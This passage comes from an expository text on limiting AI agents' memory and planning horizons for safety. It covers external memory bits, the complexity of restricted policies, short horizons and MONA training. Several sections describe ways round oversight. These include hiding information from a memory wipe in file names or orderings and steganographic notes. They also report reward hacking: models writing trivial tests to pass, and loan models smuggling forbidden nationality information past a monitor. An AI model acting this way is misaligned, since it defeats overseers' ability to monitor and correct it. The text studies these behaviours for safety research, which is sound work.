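In their design, the agent's policy is memoryless, but it reads a few external bits along with the current observation, and it can change those bits as well as act on the world. With L bits, the agent is as powerful as a finite-state controller with 2^L memory states, because each setting of the bits serves as one memory state and the policy supplies both of the controller's rules. Three bits would be enough for the five-state tiger controller.

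The designer can let the agent change its L memory bits while it acts, which multiplies the number of possible actions by 2^L. Or the designer can make writing to memory a separate action, which keeps the list of actions short but uses up a step each time the agent writes. Peshkin and colleagues mostly recommend separate writing because it makes learning simpler.

The researchers gave the cart one bit of memory, with one action to set it and another to clear it. On a route with five locations, they trained two learning algorithms 50 times each, for 1,000 trials per run. Both usually found the best route, which took nine steps, although some runs later lost it. The researchers then added a second loading station, where picking up a load led to a penalty. One algorithm still came close to the best policy every time. The other, a version of the eligibility-trace method that Loch and Singh used,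 did not. It assigned the penalty equally to every action leading up to it, while the more successful algorithm assigned most of the penalty to the unusual action that had caused it.

Peshkin and colleagues describe two earlier uses of external memory. Littman used a complete model of the world to search for good policies, while Mario Martín's programs learned without one and could stack simulated blocks.

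This kind of writing lets an agent get around a memory wipe. Bobble could rename a file when its trial ended and check the name later. Blocking obvious notes wouldn't be enough, because almost any choice with a lasting effect can store information. An agent that can put 20 files in any order has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements, enough to store 61 bits. The six-bit counter that defeats 50 hidden tests would need only about a tenth of that.

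If an agent can write only to a particular file, the overseer can read that file and delete from it, which is also the main advantage of DeChant's detachable store. Language-model agents that keep notes already work partly this way. The overseer can also limit the file's size, or change one bit and check whether the agent acts differently. All of this is harder to do with memory hidden inside a neural network.

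Reading the bits doesn't always reveal what they mean. The tiger controller's states are easy to interpret because we have labelled them, but a trained agent might use the same three bits in an arbitrary code. An overseer can still work out the code when there are only five memory states and two possible sounds, by following all ten transitions. A long text file is harder to check, because an innocent-looking sentence could carry a second message in its wording. The overseer can have someone else reword the notes before the agent sees them again. This should preserve the facts the agent needs and destroy most codes that depend on the exact wording, although it will also lose any useful detail that the rewriter mistakes for padding.

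## How hard it is to find the best restricted policy

Calculating exactly how much a memory limit reduces an agent's performance requires comparing the best policy within the limit to the best policy without it. In all but the smallest tasks, a computer has to search for both policies, and the search can be very hard.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. *P* contains the problems that a program can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of that length. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a program can solve with memory bounded in the same way, however long it runs. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

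P is contained in NP, which is contained in PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

### The difficulty for each kind of agent

The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether some policy reaches a target value.

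| What the agent can use | Length of task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | Fixed or unlimited | P-complete |
| Its whole history | Fixed | PSPACE-complete |
| Its whole history | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| The current observation, deterministic | Fixed or unlimited | NP-complete |
| The current observation, stochastic | Unlimited, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| No observations, deterministic, no clock | Unlimited, discounted | In P |
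| No observations, stochastic, no clock | Unlimited, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE |

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the results in the first two rows. They also showed that even after unlimited preparation, an agent following the best history-dependent policy would probably need too much time or memory to choose its next action.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved the undecidability result in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. No program can always tell whether some policy for an endless POMDP beats a given threshold, with or without discounting. Their proof adapts an older result about machines that move at random between hidden states as they read a string of symbols. The older problem is to decide whether any string makes the machine accept with a high enough probability, where the string corresponds to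 an agent's list of actions. Even small worlds can pose this difficulty. Rote (2024) shows in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* that the older problem is undecidable even for one fixed machine with 11 states, where only the starting probabilities vary.

With discounting, only the exact comparison with the threshold is undecidable. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a planner can ignore it and still get within 0.01 of the best value, given enough computing time. No such cut-off exists when the measure is average reward over an endless run, and *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that no program can even approximate the best value there.

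A memory limit makes the problem decidable. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a program could in principle try them all. But Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-complete.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a task

Lusena and colleagues give a proof that starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has a list of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to choose values that satisfy every clause. The problem is NP-complete, and any such puzzle can become a task for an agent:

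1. The agent sees the name of a variable from the first clause and answers "true" or "false".
2. If the answer satisfies the clause, the agent moves on to the next clause.
3. If it doesn't, the agent sees the next variable in the same clause. If no answer satisfies the clause, the task ends with no reward.
4. The agent gets a reward of 1 once it has satisfied every clause.

A deterministic memoryless agent has to give the same answer every time it sees A, so its policy is one attempt at the puzzle. It gets the reward only if that attempt is correct. A fast method for finding the best memoryless policy would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

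The same task is trivial for an agent with memory, which can keep track of which clause it has reached, call A true in one clause and false in the next, and always collect the reward. Without memory, the agent therefore loses the whole reward if the puzzle has no solution, and none of it otherwise. Randomising can reduce this loss but can't remove it, because to be certain of the reward the agent would have to succeed however its coin tosses fell, including when they gave consistent answers.

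### Why randomising leads to square roots

An agent with no observations, no clock and no randomness can only repeat one action, so an overseer can find the best policy by trying each action in turn. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that letting the agent randomise makes the problem NP-hard. They also show that the randomised problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number.

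A small undiscounted version of their construction shows where the square roots come from. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two locked rooms, which it can't tell apart. Each room needs a different key, and each attempt costs 2 in the first room and 3 in the second. If the agent tries the first key with probability p every time, its expected cost is

½ · 2/p + ½ · 3/(1 − p).

The best p is √2/(√2 + √3), about 0.45, which gives a cost of (√2 + √3)²/2, about 4.95. With more rooms, the sum of square roots has more terms. Deciding whether the agent can meet a cost target means deciding whether that sum is below a given number.

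A calculator can settle most such comparisons, but some sums are very close to a whole number. For example, √99 + √101 is about 19.99975. Longer sums might be much closer, and nobody has proved that computing a manageable number of digits is always enough. Elder (2026), in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, confirms that the problem is still open and explains why OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming doesn't settle it. That algorithm works on linear constraints, and writing this problem as linear constraints would require putting the square roots themselves into the input.

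Vlassis and colleagues placed the policy problem in PSPACE by writing it as a system of polynomial inequalities. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a tighter upper bound, placing all problems of this form in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE based on counting solutions. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. The policy problem is still NP-hard, so the tighter bound doesn't provide a fast method.

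Some less exact questions are easier to classify. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that one such question is in NP: whether an agent with a fixed amount of memory can get its chance of reaching a goal as close to 1 as we like.

### Settling for a good policy

Lusena and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a deterministic memoryless policy worth even a small fixed percentage of the best one. Suppose the puzzle task gives a reward of 1 for failure and 200 for success, and a fast algorithm guarantees at least 1 per cent of the best possible value. If the puzzle has a solution, the best policy is worth 200, so the algorithm must return a policy worth at least 2. The only such policies are worth 200, so the algorithm has solved the puzzle. A larger reward for success rules out any smaller percentage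 in the same way.

Finding a policy guaranteed to do at least as well as the average policy is just as hard. If any policy succeeds, the average over all policies is above 1, so every policy that reaches the average must also succeed.

Finding a good policy remains hard when the agent has a clock. Even if it makes no observations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed percentage of the best value unless P = NP. For agents that use their whole history, a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the best value would imply P = PSPACE. These results don't cover stochastic memoryless policies. In *Open Problem*, Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) posed as an open question how to find a good approximation method for those policies.

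### Computing the cost itself

Berker and colleagues show that the value of recall is NP-hard to compute, even with only one player. They also rule out a method that gets within any chosen percentage of this value in time polynomial in the size of the game and the precision required, unless fast randomised programs can solve every NP problem without error.

Their result is worse for players who settle for a policy that no change at a single decision point would improve, which the method of van Zuijlen and Antunes can produce. If we compute the value of recall from the worst such policy, approximating it within any factor is NP-hard.

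An overseer might instead restore part of the agent's memory by letting it tell apart a few situations that it currently confuses. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the most valuable distinctions is NP-hard, even if the overseer can instantly look up the best payoff for any choice, because there are too many choices to check. For example, there are about 850 million ways to choose 10 distinctions from a list of 40.

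The overseer can still put an upper limit on the value lost by restricting the agent, as Cohen and Parmentier did. A simple limit is the best value for an agent that sees the true state, which is relatively easy to compute, minus the value of any memoryless policy. In the two-state example from Singh and colleagues, this limit is 10 and the true loss is 9. The limit is much less useful in the tiger problem, where an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 per step and a memoryless agent earns −1. That gives a limit of 11, but the five-state controller beats the memoryless agent by only about 2.1.

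### Searching and checking

Evaluating a policy is often much easier than finding it. If a controller has m memory states and the world has n states, there are nm pairs of memory state and world state. The value of each pair is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the pairs that can follow. This gives nm linear equations, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in nm. The tiger problem has two world states, so its five-state controller can be evaluated by solving ten equations.

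Cohen and Parmentier list a test problem with 300 states, 28 observations and 4 actions, although they report no results for it. Evaluating one memoryless policy without a clock means solving 300 equations, but there are 4²⁸, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, deterministic policies of this kind. A computer that checked a million per second would need more than 2,000 years to try them all.

The search is hard because several states can share an observation, so a change of action that helps in one of them can do harm in another. The number of policies doesn't by itself make it hard. If the agent could tell all 300 states apart, it would have about 10¹⁸⁰ deterministic policies to choose from, but an algorithm could still find the best one in polynomial time, because it could improve the action in each state without making any other state worse.

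Checking can also be hard when a policy has a short description but covers a huge number of cases. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (Mundhenk, 2000) shows that computing the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A neural network that reads long documents is a similar case, since nobody could write out its action for every possible document. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) finds that, in worlds that include a counter with no upper limit, checking a compactly described policy can be as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

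### Does this favour restricted agents?

An agent can benefit from memory without finding the best policy. In the tiger problem, for example, the rule for counting sounds is easy to find. Restricting agents can therefore reduce performance even when nobody can find the best unrestricted policy. Agents may lose little from the restriction when search is the main obstacle, as in the office problem, where a memoryless policy beat earlier methods that used memory.

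Cohen and Parmentier also tested a planner that tracks its belief state but plans as if it will act without memory over the next two to five steps. It took at most about half a second to choose an action, and it did at least as well as a leading solver on most problems.

Restricting memory can even make the search harder, as it does in the puzzle task. Vlassis and colleagues cite a similar result for agents that can see the true state. Finding the best policy for these agents takes polynomial time, but finding the best controller of a limited size is NP-hard.

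The argument that restricted agents are easier to verify is stronger, at least for small controllers. An overseer can compute the exact probability of harm by replacing the reward in the equations with a 1 for entering a forbidden state. Repeated trials can easily miss rare harm.

The equations' results are only as accurate as the model of the world behind them, and the number of equations grows quickly with memory, reaching about 315 million with 20 bits of memory and 300 world states. They also cover only one policy. An overseer who wants to know before training whether any memoryless agent could do serious harm has to search for the most harmful policy, which is as hard as searching for the best one. The overseer can skip this search if even an agent that saw the true state couldn't cause the harm, because no agent with less information could either.

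NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every task unless P = NP, but none of these results shows that a particular practical task is hard. Cohen and Parmentier's solver proved that it had found the best memoryless policy with a clock on 24 of 28 problems within an hour, including 17 in under a minute. The number of states was a poor guide to solving time. The tiger problem has two states and took 945 seconds, while a grid with 16 states took 14 seconds.

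Special structure can also make a task manageable. Lusena and colleagues cite a method that approximates the best history-dependent policy when the aim is to reach a goal and only a limited number of states share each observation. But success on small test problems is weak evidence of success on tasks with many more states. Thirty yes-or-no facts can describe over a billion states. Lusena and colleagues prove that for tasks with compact descriptions like this, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a fixed amount of the best value, even if the agent sees the full state. This result holds whether or not P = NP.

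In practice, an overseer will probably train one agent with memory and one without, and compare their scores. The difference reflects both the performance lost to the restriction and any failure of training to find the best policy of either kind. If the memoryless agent does badly, the overseer can't tell from the scores alone whether more training would close the gap or whether no memoryless policy can do better.

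## Short planning horizons

Shortening an agent's horizon makes planning much easier. With four actions available at each step, an agent that looks ten steps ahead has about a million action sequences to compare, while one that looks a single step ahead has four. The agents considered here can remember everything, so any performance they lose comes from ignoring future rewards.

### Three kinds of short sight

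An agent can be short-sighted because it has a low discount factor γ or because it looks ahead only a fixed number of steps, H. With a low γ, the agent counts every future reward but gives later ones very little weight. With a fixed look-ahead, it finds the best plan for the next H rewards, takes the first action, and then plans again from the state it reaches. An agent that considers only the next reward is the extreme case of both, with γ = 0 or H = 1.

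Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now to receive 10 units k steps later. An agent with discount factor γ makes this trade if 10γ^k is greater than 1, while an agent with a fixed look-ahead makes it if the 10 units arrive within its window.

| Agent | Longest wait it will accept |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 229 steps |
| γ = 0.9 | 21 steps |
| γ = 0.5 | 3 steps |
| γ below 0.1 | Never invests |
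| Look-ahead of 10 steps | 9 steps |
| One-step choice | Never invests |

An agent with a fixed look-ahead may also put a job off for ever. Suppose finishing the job gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, each step of delay gives 0.1, and the agent maximises the undiscounted sum of its next three rewards. Its best plan is to delay twice and then finish, for a total of 10.2. After each delay, the window moves forward one step, so the best plan is again to delay twice before finishing. If the run also has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step, finishing at once is worth 10 and delaying for ever is worth only 2. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would finish immediately, because delaying by one step is worth only 0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.6.

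### How far ahead is far enough

Suppose an agent uses the task's own discount factor, γ, but looks only H steps ahead. If every reward is between 0 and R, no policy can earn a total discounted reward of more than R/(1 − γ). The rewards after the first H steps are worth at most γ^H · R/(1 − γ), so the value of the agent's first plan is within that amount of the best possible value.

At the next step, the agent can keep the rest of its old plan and add one more action at the end. This can't lower the total, because no reward is negative. The agent therefore always earns at least the value of its first plan, and

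loss ≤ γ^H · R/(1 − γ).

The loss is at most a fraction γ^H of the maximum return, where γ is the discount factor and H is the planning horizon in steps. With γ = 0.99, this bound falls below 1 per cent at H = 459.

A looser but more common bound also covers planners that add a rough estimate of the value of the state where their window ends. It divides by 1 − γ a second time because it allows for a new error at every later decision. Under this bound, the agent needs to look 917 steps ahead, or 986 in versions with an extra factor of 2.

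Lowering the discount factor gives an even weaker guarantee. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) bounds the loss from planning with a discount factor γ lower than the task's own. If the task's factor is 0.99, the bound as a share of the maximum return is (0.99 − γ)/(1 − γ). This is 90 per cent at γ = 0.9, and keeping it under 1 per cent requires a γ of at least 0.9899.

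These guarantees are pessimistic because they cover the worst case, in which one early choice determines whether the agent gets the maximum reward or nothing from step H onwards, and no reward inside the window helps it choose. Few tasks are like this. Suppose the agent's current job has a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step, when an unrelated one begins. Nothing the agent does in one job affects the next, so its effective discount factor for choosing actions is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Looking 40 steps ahead is then enough to keep the loss under 1 per cent. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study features of the rewards and state transitions that limit the loss when the agent's model is accurate.

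### When short sight costs little

Planning only one step ahead is optimal when an agent's actions don't affect the situations it meets later. A program that decides whether to pay or query each invoice may need great skill, but it doesn't need foresight if its decisions don't affect which invoices come next. Foresight becomes useful if the program can learn which suppliers make mistakes only by querying their invoices, because a query that isn't worthwhile for the current invoice may still improve later decisions.

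A one-step agent also does fairly well when its actions have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent chooses places for k cameras, one at a time, and its reward for each camera is the extra area that comes into view. The more cameras there are already, the less a new one can add. Let V be the area that the best k cameras would cover. At any stage, adding all of those cameras would bring the total to at least V, so at least one of them would close 1/k or more of the remaining gap. The one-step agent picks the camera that adds the most, so it closes at least as much. After k choices, the gap is at most

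(1 − 1/k)^k · V < V/e,

where e is about 2.718. The agent therefore covers at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the best possible area.

With two cameras, the guarantee is 75 per cent. Suppose camera A would cover six of a shop's 12 shelves, camera B the other six, and camera C four of A's shelves and three of B's. The one-step agent picks C first because it covers the most shelves, seven, and then adds B for three more. It covers ten shelves, while A and B together would cover all 12.

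The guarantee disappears when actions are worth more together than separately. If fetching a key carries a small penalty and the key opens a box full of money, a one-step agent never fetches the key. Farquhar and colleagues call cheating that relies on such combinations of actions *multi-step reward hacking*, and their coding model cheated this way. If an agent's measured reward has diminishing returns, a short horizon sacrifices little reward, but there is also little cheating of this kind for it to prevent.

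### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent that learns its model from limited data can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the true one. Jiang, Kulesza and their co-authors generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent received between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour, estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from them, and planned as if its estimates were exact. On average, the discount factor that worked best in the actual worlds was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it increased with the amount of data.

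Jiang and colleagues attribute this to *overfitting*, which means treating accidents in the data as real patterns. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not how its actions move it between states. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, apart from ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward in each state. As γ rises, errors about these movements can make more policies look optimal. In worlds of this size, the number eventually reaches at least 256 out of 1,024. The part of their loss bound that comes from model errors also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.5.

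A similar problem arises when the model is accurate but the agent can simulate only a limited number of futures. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a task where a robot searches for valuable rocks. An intermediate planning depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

A more recent planner, described in *HaM-World* (2026), shows the same pattern. It uses a learned model, and it did best on all four test tasks when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its scores on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at its usual setting. Some of this loss may come from the search, because the planner had to cover longer plans with the same number of samples.

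Long horizons also cause problems for agents that learn values directly from recorded experience. When each estimate relies on the next, errors build up over a long run. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps on four simulated robot tasks. None could solve all four. Methods that updated their estimates across many steps at once, or divided the task into subgoals, made much better use of the extra data.

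Park and colleagues call updating estimates many steps at a time "horizon reduction", but it doesn't make the agent short-sighted. One of their tests is a combination lock in which each state has one correct move out of two, and a wrong move sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, a method that updated its estimates one step at a time got worse faster than one that used 64 steps at a time. Both methods still counted the reward at the end of the lock. An agent that counted only its next reward would have no reason to prefer either move until it was one move from the end. It would have to get there by guessing, and guessing 20 moves right in a row takes about two million steps on average.

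### One step, then random play

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated exact values for 155 deterministic tasks. They took 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from computer-generated game levels and 33 from grid worlds, and limited each to between 10 and 200 steps. In 104 of the tasks, the agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest average total reward if it moved at random from then until the end.

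An agent can choose each action by checking which one scores best when followed by random play. This rule works when random play from a good position scores better than random play from a bad one. PPO, a popular training algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks where the rule works and in only 15 of the other 51. In those other tasks, the agent has to try every sequence of k actions before random play begins. Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* as k + log_A(m), where A is the number of actions and m is the number of random runs needed per sequence to tell good choices from bad ones.

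A value of k = 1 doesn't mean that one-step choice is enough, because the random runs continue to the end and so include distant rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated how far the agent would have to look if it ignored everything beyond its window, as the short-sighted agents above do. This distance was longer than the effective horizon in 82 per cent of the tasks. The difference is often large:

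| Task | Length | Steps to search before random play | Steps to search if later rewards don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy Maze level | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Frostbite | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Breakout | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| Freeway | 50 | 1 | 44 |
| Freeway | 200 | 3 | 150 |
| Pong | 100 | 42 | 25 |
| Breakout | 200 | 105 | 108 |

The pattern mostly holds when the tasks involve chance. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, changed the same 155 tasks so that the agent's previous action was repeated 25 per cent of the time. The one-step rule still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best return in more than half of them, and a search of two to five steps did so in many others. A learning algorithm based on this idea did as well as PPO and another standard algorithm in 85 per cent of the tasks that both could solve, but it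 solved none of the tasks where both failed.

An agent that searches only one step ahead is still far-sighted if it evaluates that step using an estimate of long-run value. To limit an agent's foresight, an overseer therefore has to look at where its value estimates come from as well as how far it searches.

### Traps, delays and costly information

A short planning horizon can lead to very large losses when early rewards are misleading. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can take or leave a reward of 1 at each of H + 1 steps. If it takes even one, it falls into a trap at the end and loses M. With H = 10 and M = 1,000, an agent that looks ten steps ahead takes all 11 rewards and finishes with −989, while an agent that takes nothing finishes with 0. Replanning doesn't help, because the agent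 has already taken the first reward by the time it can see the trap. The loss has no upper limit, since M can be arbitrarily large.

Nidadala and Guthi also describe a case in which delayed reward makes learning impossible. An agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a long run. But the agent learns only from recorded segments of H steps, which begin after that action and stop before the reward. The segments look the same whichever action came first, so the agent can't learn which was better, even from unlimited data. In Jiang and colleagues' random worlds, a short horizon helped because data were scarce, and that advantage shrinks as the agent learns more.

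Nidadala and Guthi require that two policies with different total values never look the same in the recorded segments for a shorter horizon to be safe. This condition is not enough for an agent that maximises the reward within each segment. In the trap example, the segments distinguish a greedy agent from a patient one, but they make the greedy one look better.

Gathering information is also a kind of investment, but a one-step agent will sometimes do it anyway. In the tiger problem, a one-step agent that keeps track of its belief behaves exactly like the five-state controller. It listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, because until then opening a door has a lower expected reward than the −1 for listening.

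Now suppose the agent can also wait, for a reward of 0. A one-step agent prefers waiting to listening, so it waits forever and earns nothing, while the five-state controller still earns about 1.08 per step. Looking three steps ahead is enough to make the agent listen. Two sounds agree with probability 0.745, and opening a door is then worth about 6.7, so listening twice and opening a door only if the sounds agree is worth −2 + 0.745 × 6.7, or about 3.0. An overseer who adds a harmless "do nothing" option as a safety measure could therefore stop a short-sighted agent from gathering the information it needs.

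### Why a longer horizon can do worse

A longer horizon can reduce performance even when the agent's model is perfect and its search is complete. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The following rewards produce this result:

| Steps counted | Upper path (1, −10, 100) | Lower path (−1, 10, −100) | Agent's choice |
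|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

The one-step agent makes the right choice by luck. Planning over the full task is always at least as good as planning over part of it, but performance can rise and fall as the horizon grows from one step to the full task. An overseer who extends an agent's horizon from one step to two and sees it do worse can't conclude that three steps would be even worse.

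The same irregularity weakens the safety argument for short horizons. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent may start a harmful plan longer than its horizon if the early steps happen to earn high reward. It can then finish the plan once the final reward is within its horizon. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning, because an agent is unlikely to find a successful long-term deception by accident.

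### Short horizons and risk

A short horizon can make an agent take more risks if a bad outcome would end its run. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budgets rise and fall with their rewards. An agent must stop when its budget reaches zero, and it bears no loss beyond that point.

In their example, an AI assistant's budget is its user's patience. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and one step left.

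| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward if the agent can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, who bears the whole loss. The assistant chooses the extremely detailed one because it is penalized no more for a loss of 100 than for a loss of 10.

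With a longer horizon, the assistant also stands to lose future rewards if the user leaves. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that it stops giving the risky answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 steps. At low budgets, it then prefers to ask for more detail and slowly build up the user's patience. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer at any horizon, because a single bad outcome can't end the conversation.

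A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant with a budget of 10 can lose only 10, whether the penalty for the worst outcome is 100 or 1,000. The user could increase the reward for the safe action, asking for detail, but the assistant would prefer it only if that reward exceeded 9. A better solution, if the overseer can arrange it, is to count the whole loss in the assistant's reward. Even an assistant with one step left would then choose the moderate answer.

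## Short-sighted training guided by far-sighted approval

A one-step agent won't fetch the key to a box full of money unless its overseer rewards it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues built their training method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), on approval rewards of this kind.

### Three training objectives

Suppose fetching the key costs 0.1, opening the box on the next step gives 10, and doing nothing gives 0. With γ = 0.9, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

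r(s, a) + γ · V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the expected discounted total of all later rewards from the next state. Fetching the key is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, so the agent learns to do it.

One-step training keeps only r(s, a). Fetching the key is then worth −0.1, and the agent leaves it where it is. MONA puts a different second term in place of the one that one-step training removed:

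r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the approval reward. An overseer who knows what the key is for might give it 9, which brings the total back to 8.9. An overseer who sees no use for the key gives it nothing, and the agent ignores it.

Developers can do this with existing training algorithms. They record complete runs, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on every step as if it were a whole run.

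Even if each step is rated, an agent trained on the sum of its ratings over a run has a reason to use an early step to raise its later ratings. Under MONA, a rating affects only the action it was given for.

*MONA Three Month Later*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compares MONA with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. That training is already short-sighted, because people rate single responses and the chatbot learns to get higher ratings. MONA can also use rewards from the environment, such as whether a program passes its tests, and can count them over more than one step.

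### Approval-directed agents

Farquhar and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents* as having a similar aim. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program would look for moves its overseer would think are good, rather than moves that win as an ordinary program does, so it would play a brilliant move only if the overseer would see the point of it.

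In return, the overseer doesn't have to specify a goal in advance that covers every situation. They can decide what they approve of as situations arise, and they can approve of changes to the agent's own design. If they rate actions carelessly, the likely result is a careless agent, which is easier to notice and correct than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

The ratings need to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an agent must choose between a bridge and a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the better option 1 and the other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead give −1,000 to crossing a bridge that was about to collapse, the expected rating for crossing falls to 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and the agent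 takes the detour. Alternatively, the overseer could rate the decision based on what the agent knew at the time.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives that MONA removes. Their diagram has an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward credited to that action in training.

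In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the run. Each of these states affects a reward the agent is trained on, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from its action onwards. Under MONA, the agent is trained only on the immediate reward and the approval, so it has a control incentive on those two and on the state its action immediately produces, but not on any later state or reward.

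This is why MONA should stop a coding model from writing easy tests to raise the score of the program it writes later. The tests still affect that score, but the score no longer counts towards the model's reward for writing them.

The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look good. It also describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained agent is trying to do. It holds only if the overseer rates the action without waiting for its results, because otherwise the action can affect the approval through later states.

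### Writing tests and code

Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary training the same rewards and ratings in each of their three main experiments. The only difference was how far back the training passed credit to earlier actions.

The coding task used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already good at simple programming. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. For each problem, it wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

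Ten models were trained with MONA and ten with ordinary training. After 300 to 400 training steps, both groups were making fewer obvious mistakes. By about 500 steps, the models with ordinary training were typically writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, one of them tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. A model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The models with ordinary training scored higher on their own tests, while the MONA models scored higher on tests they had not written.

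Even a small difference in reward can favour cheating. Returning the list unsorted saved eight characters, which earned an extra 0.016 because the length penalty was 0.002 per character. The model lost no reward for writing ten identical tests, because each one was valid and correct.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The model could write a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. It sometimes did this, but such programs were long, so the length penalty discouraged them.

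### Deciding on loans

In the loan task, each fictional application included the applicant's income, expenses and nationality, along with details such as age and occupation. The researchers built the data so that comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while nationality gave it every time. The model had to summarise the application without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

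Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could reach 1. Any average well above 0.4 is a sign of cheating, which makes this experiment easier to interpret than most.

Across five runs per method, the models trained with MONA scored close to 0.4 and those with ordinary training scored higher. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the scores of the models with ordinary training but made little difference to those trained with MONA. The models with ordinary training had learned to pass the forbidden information to their later decisions in a form that the monitor didn't detect.

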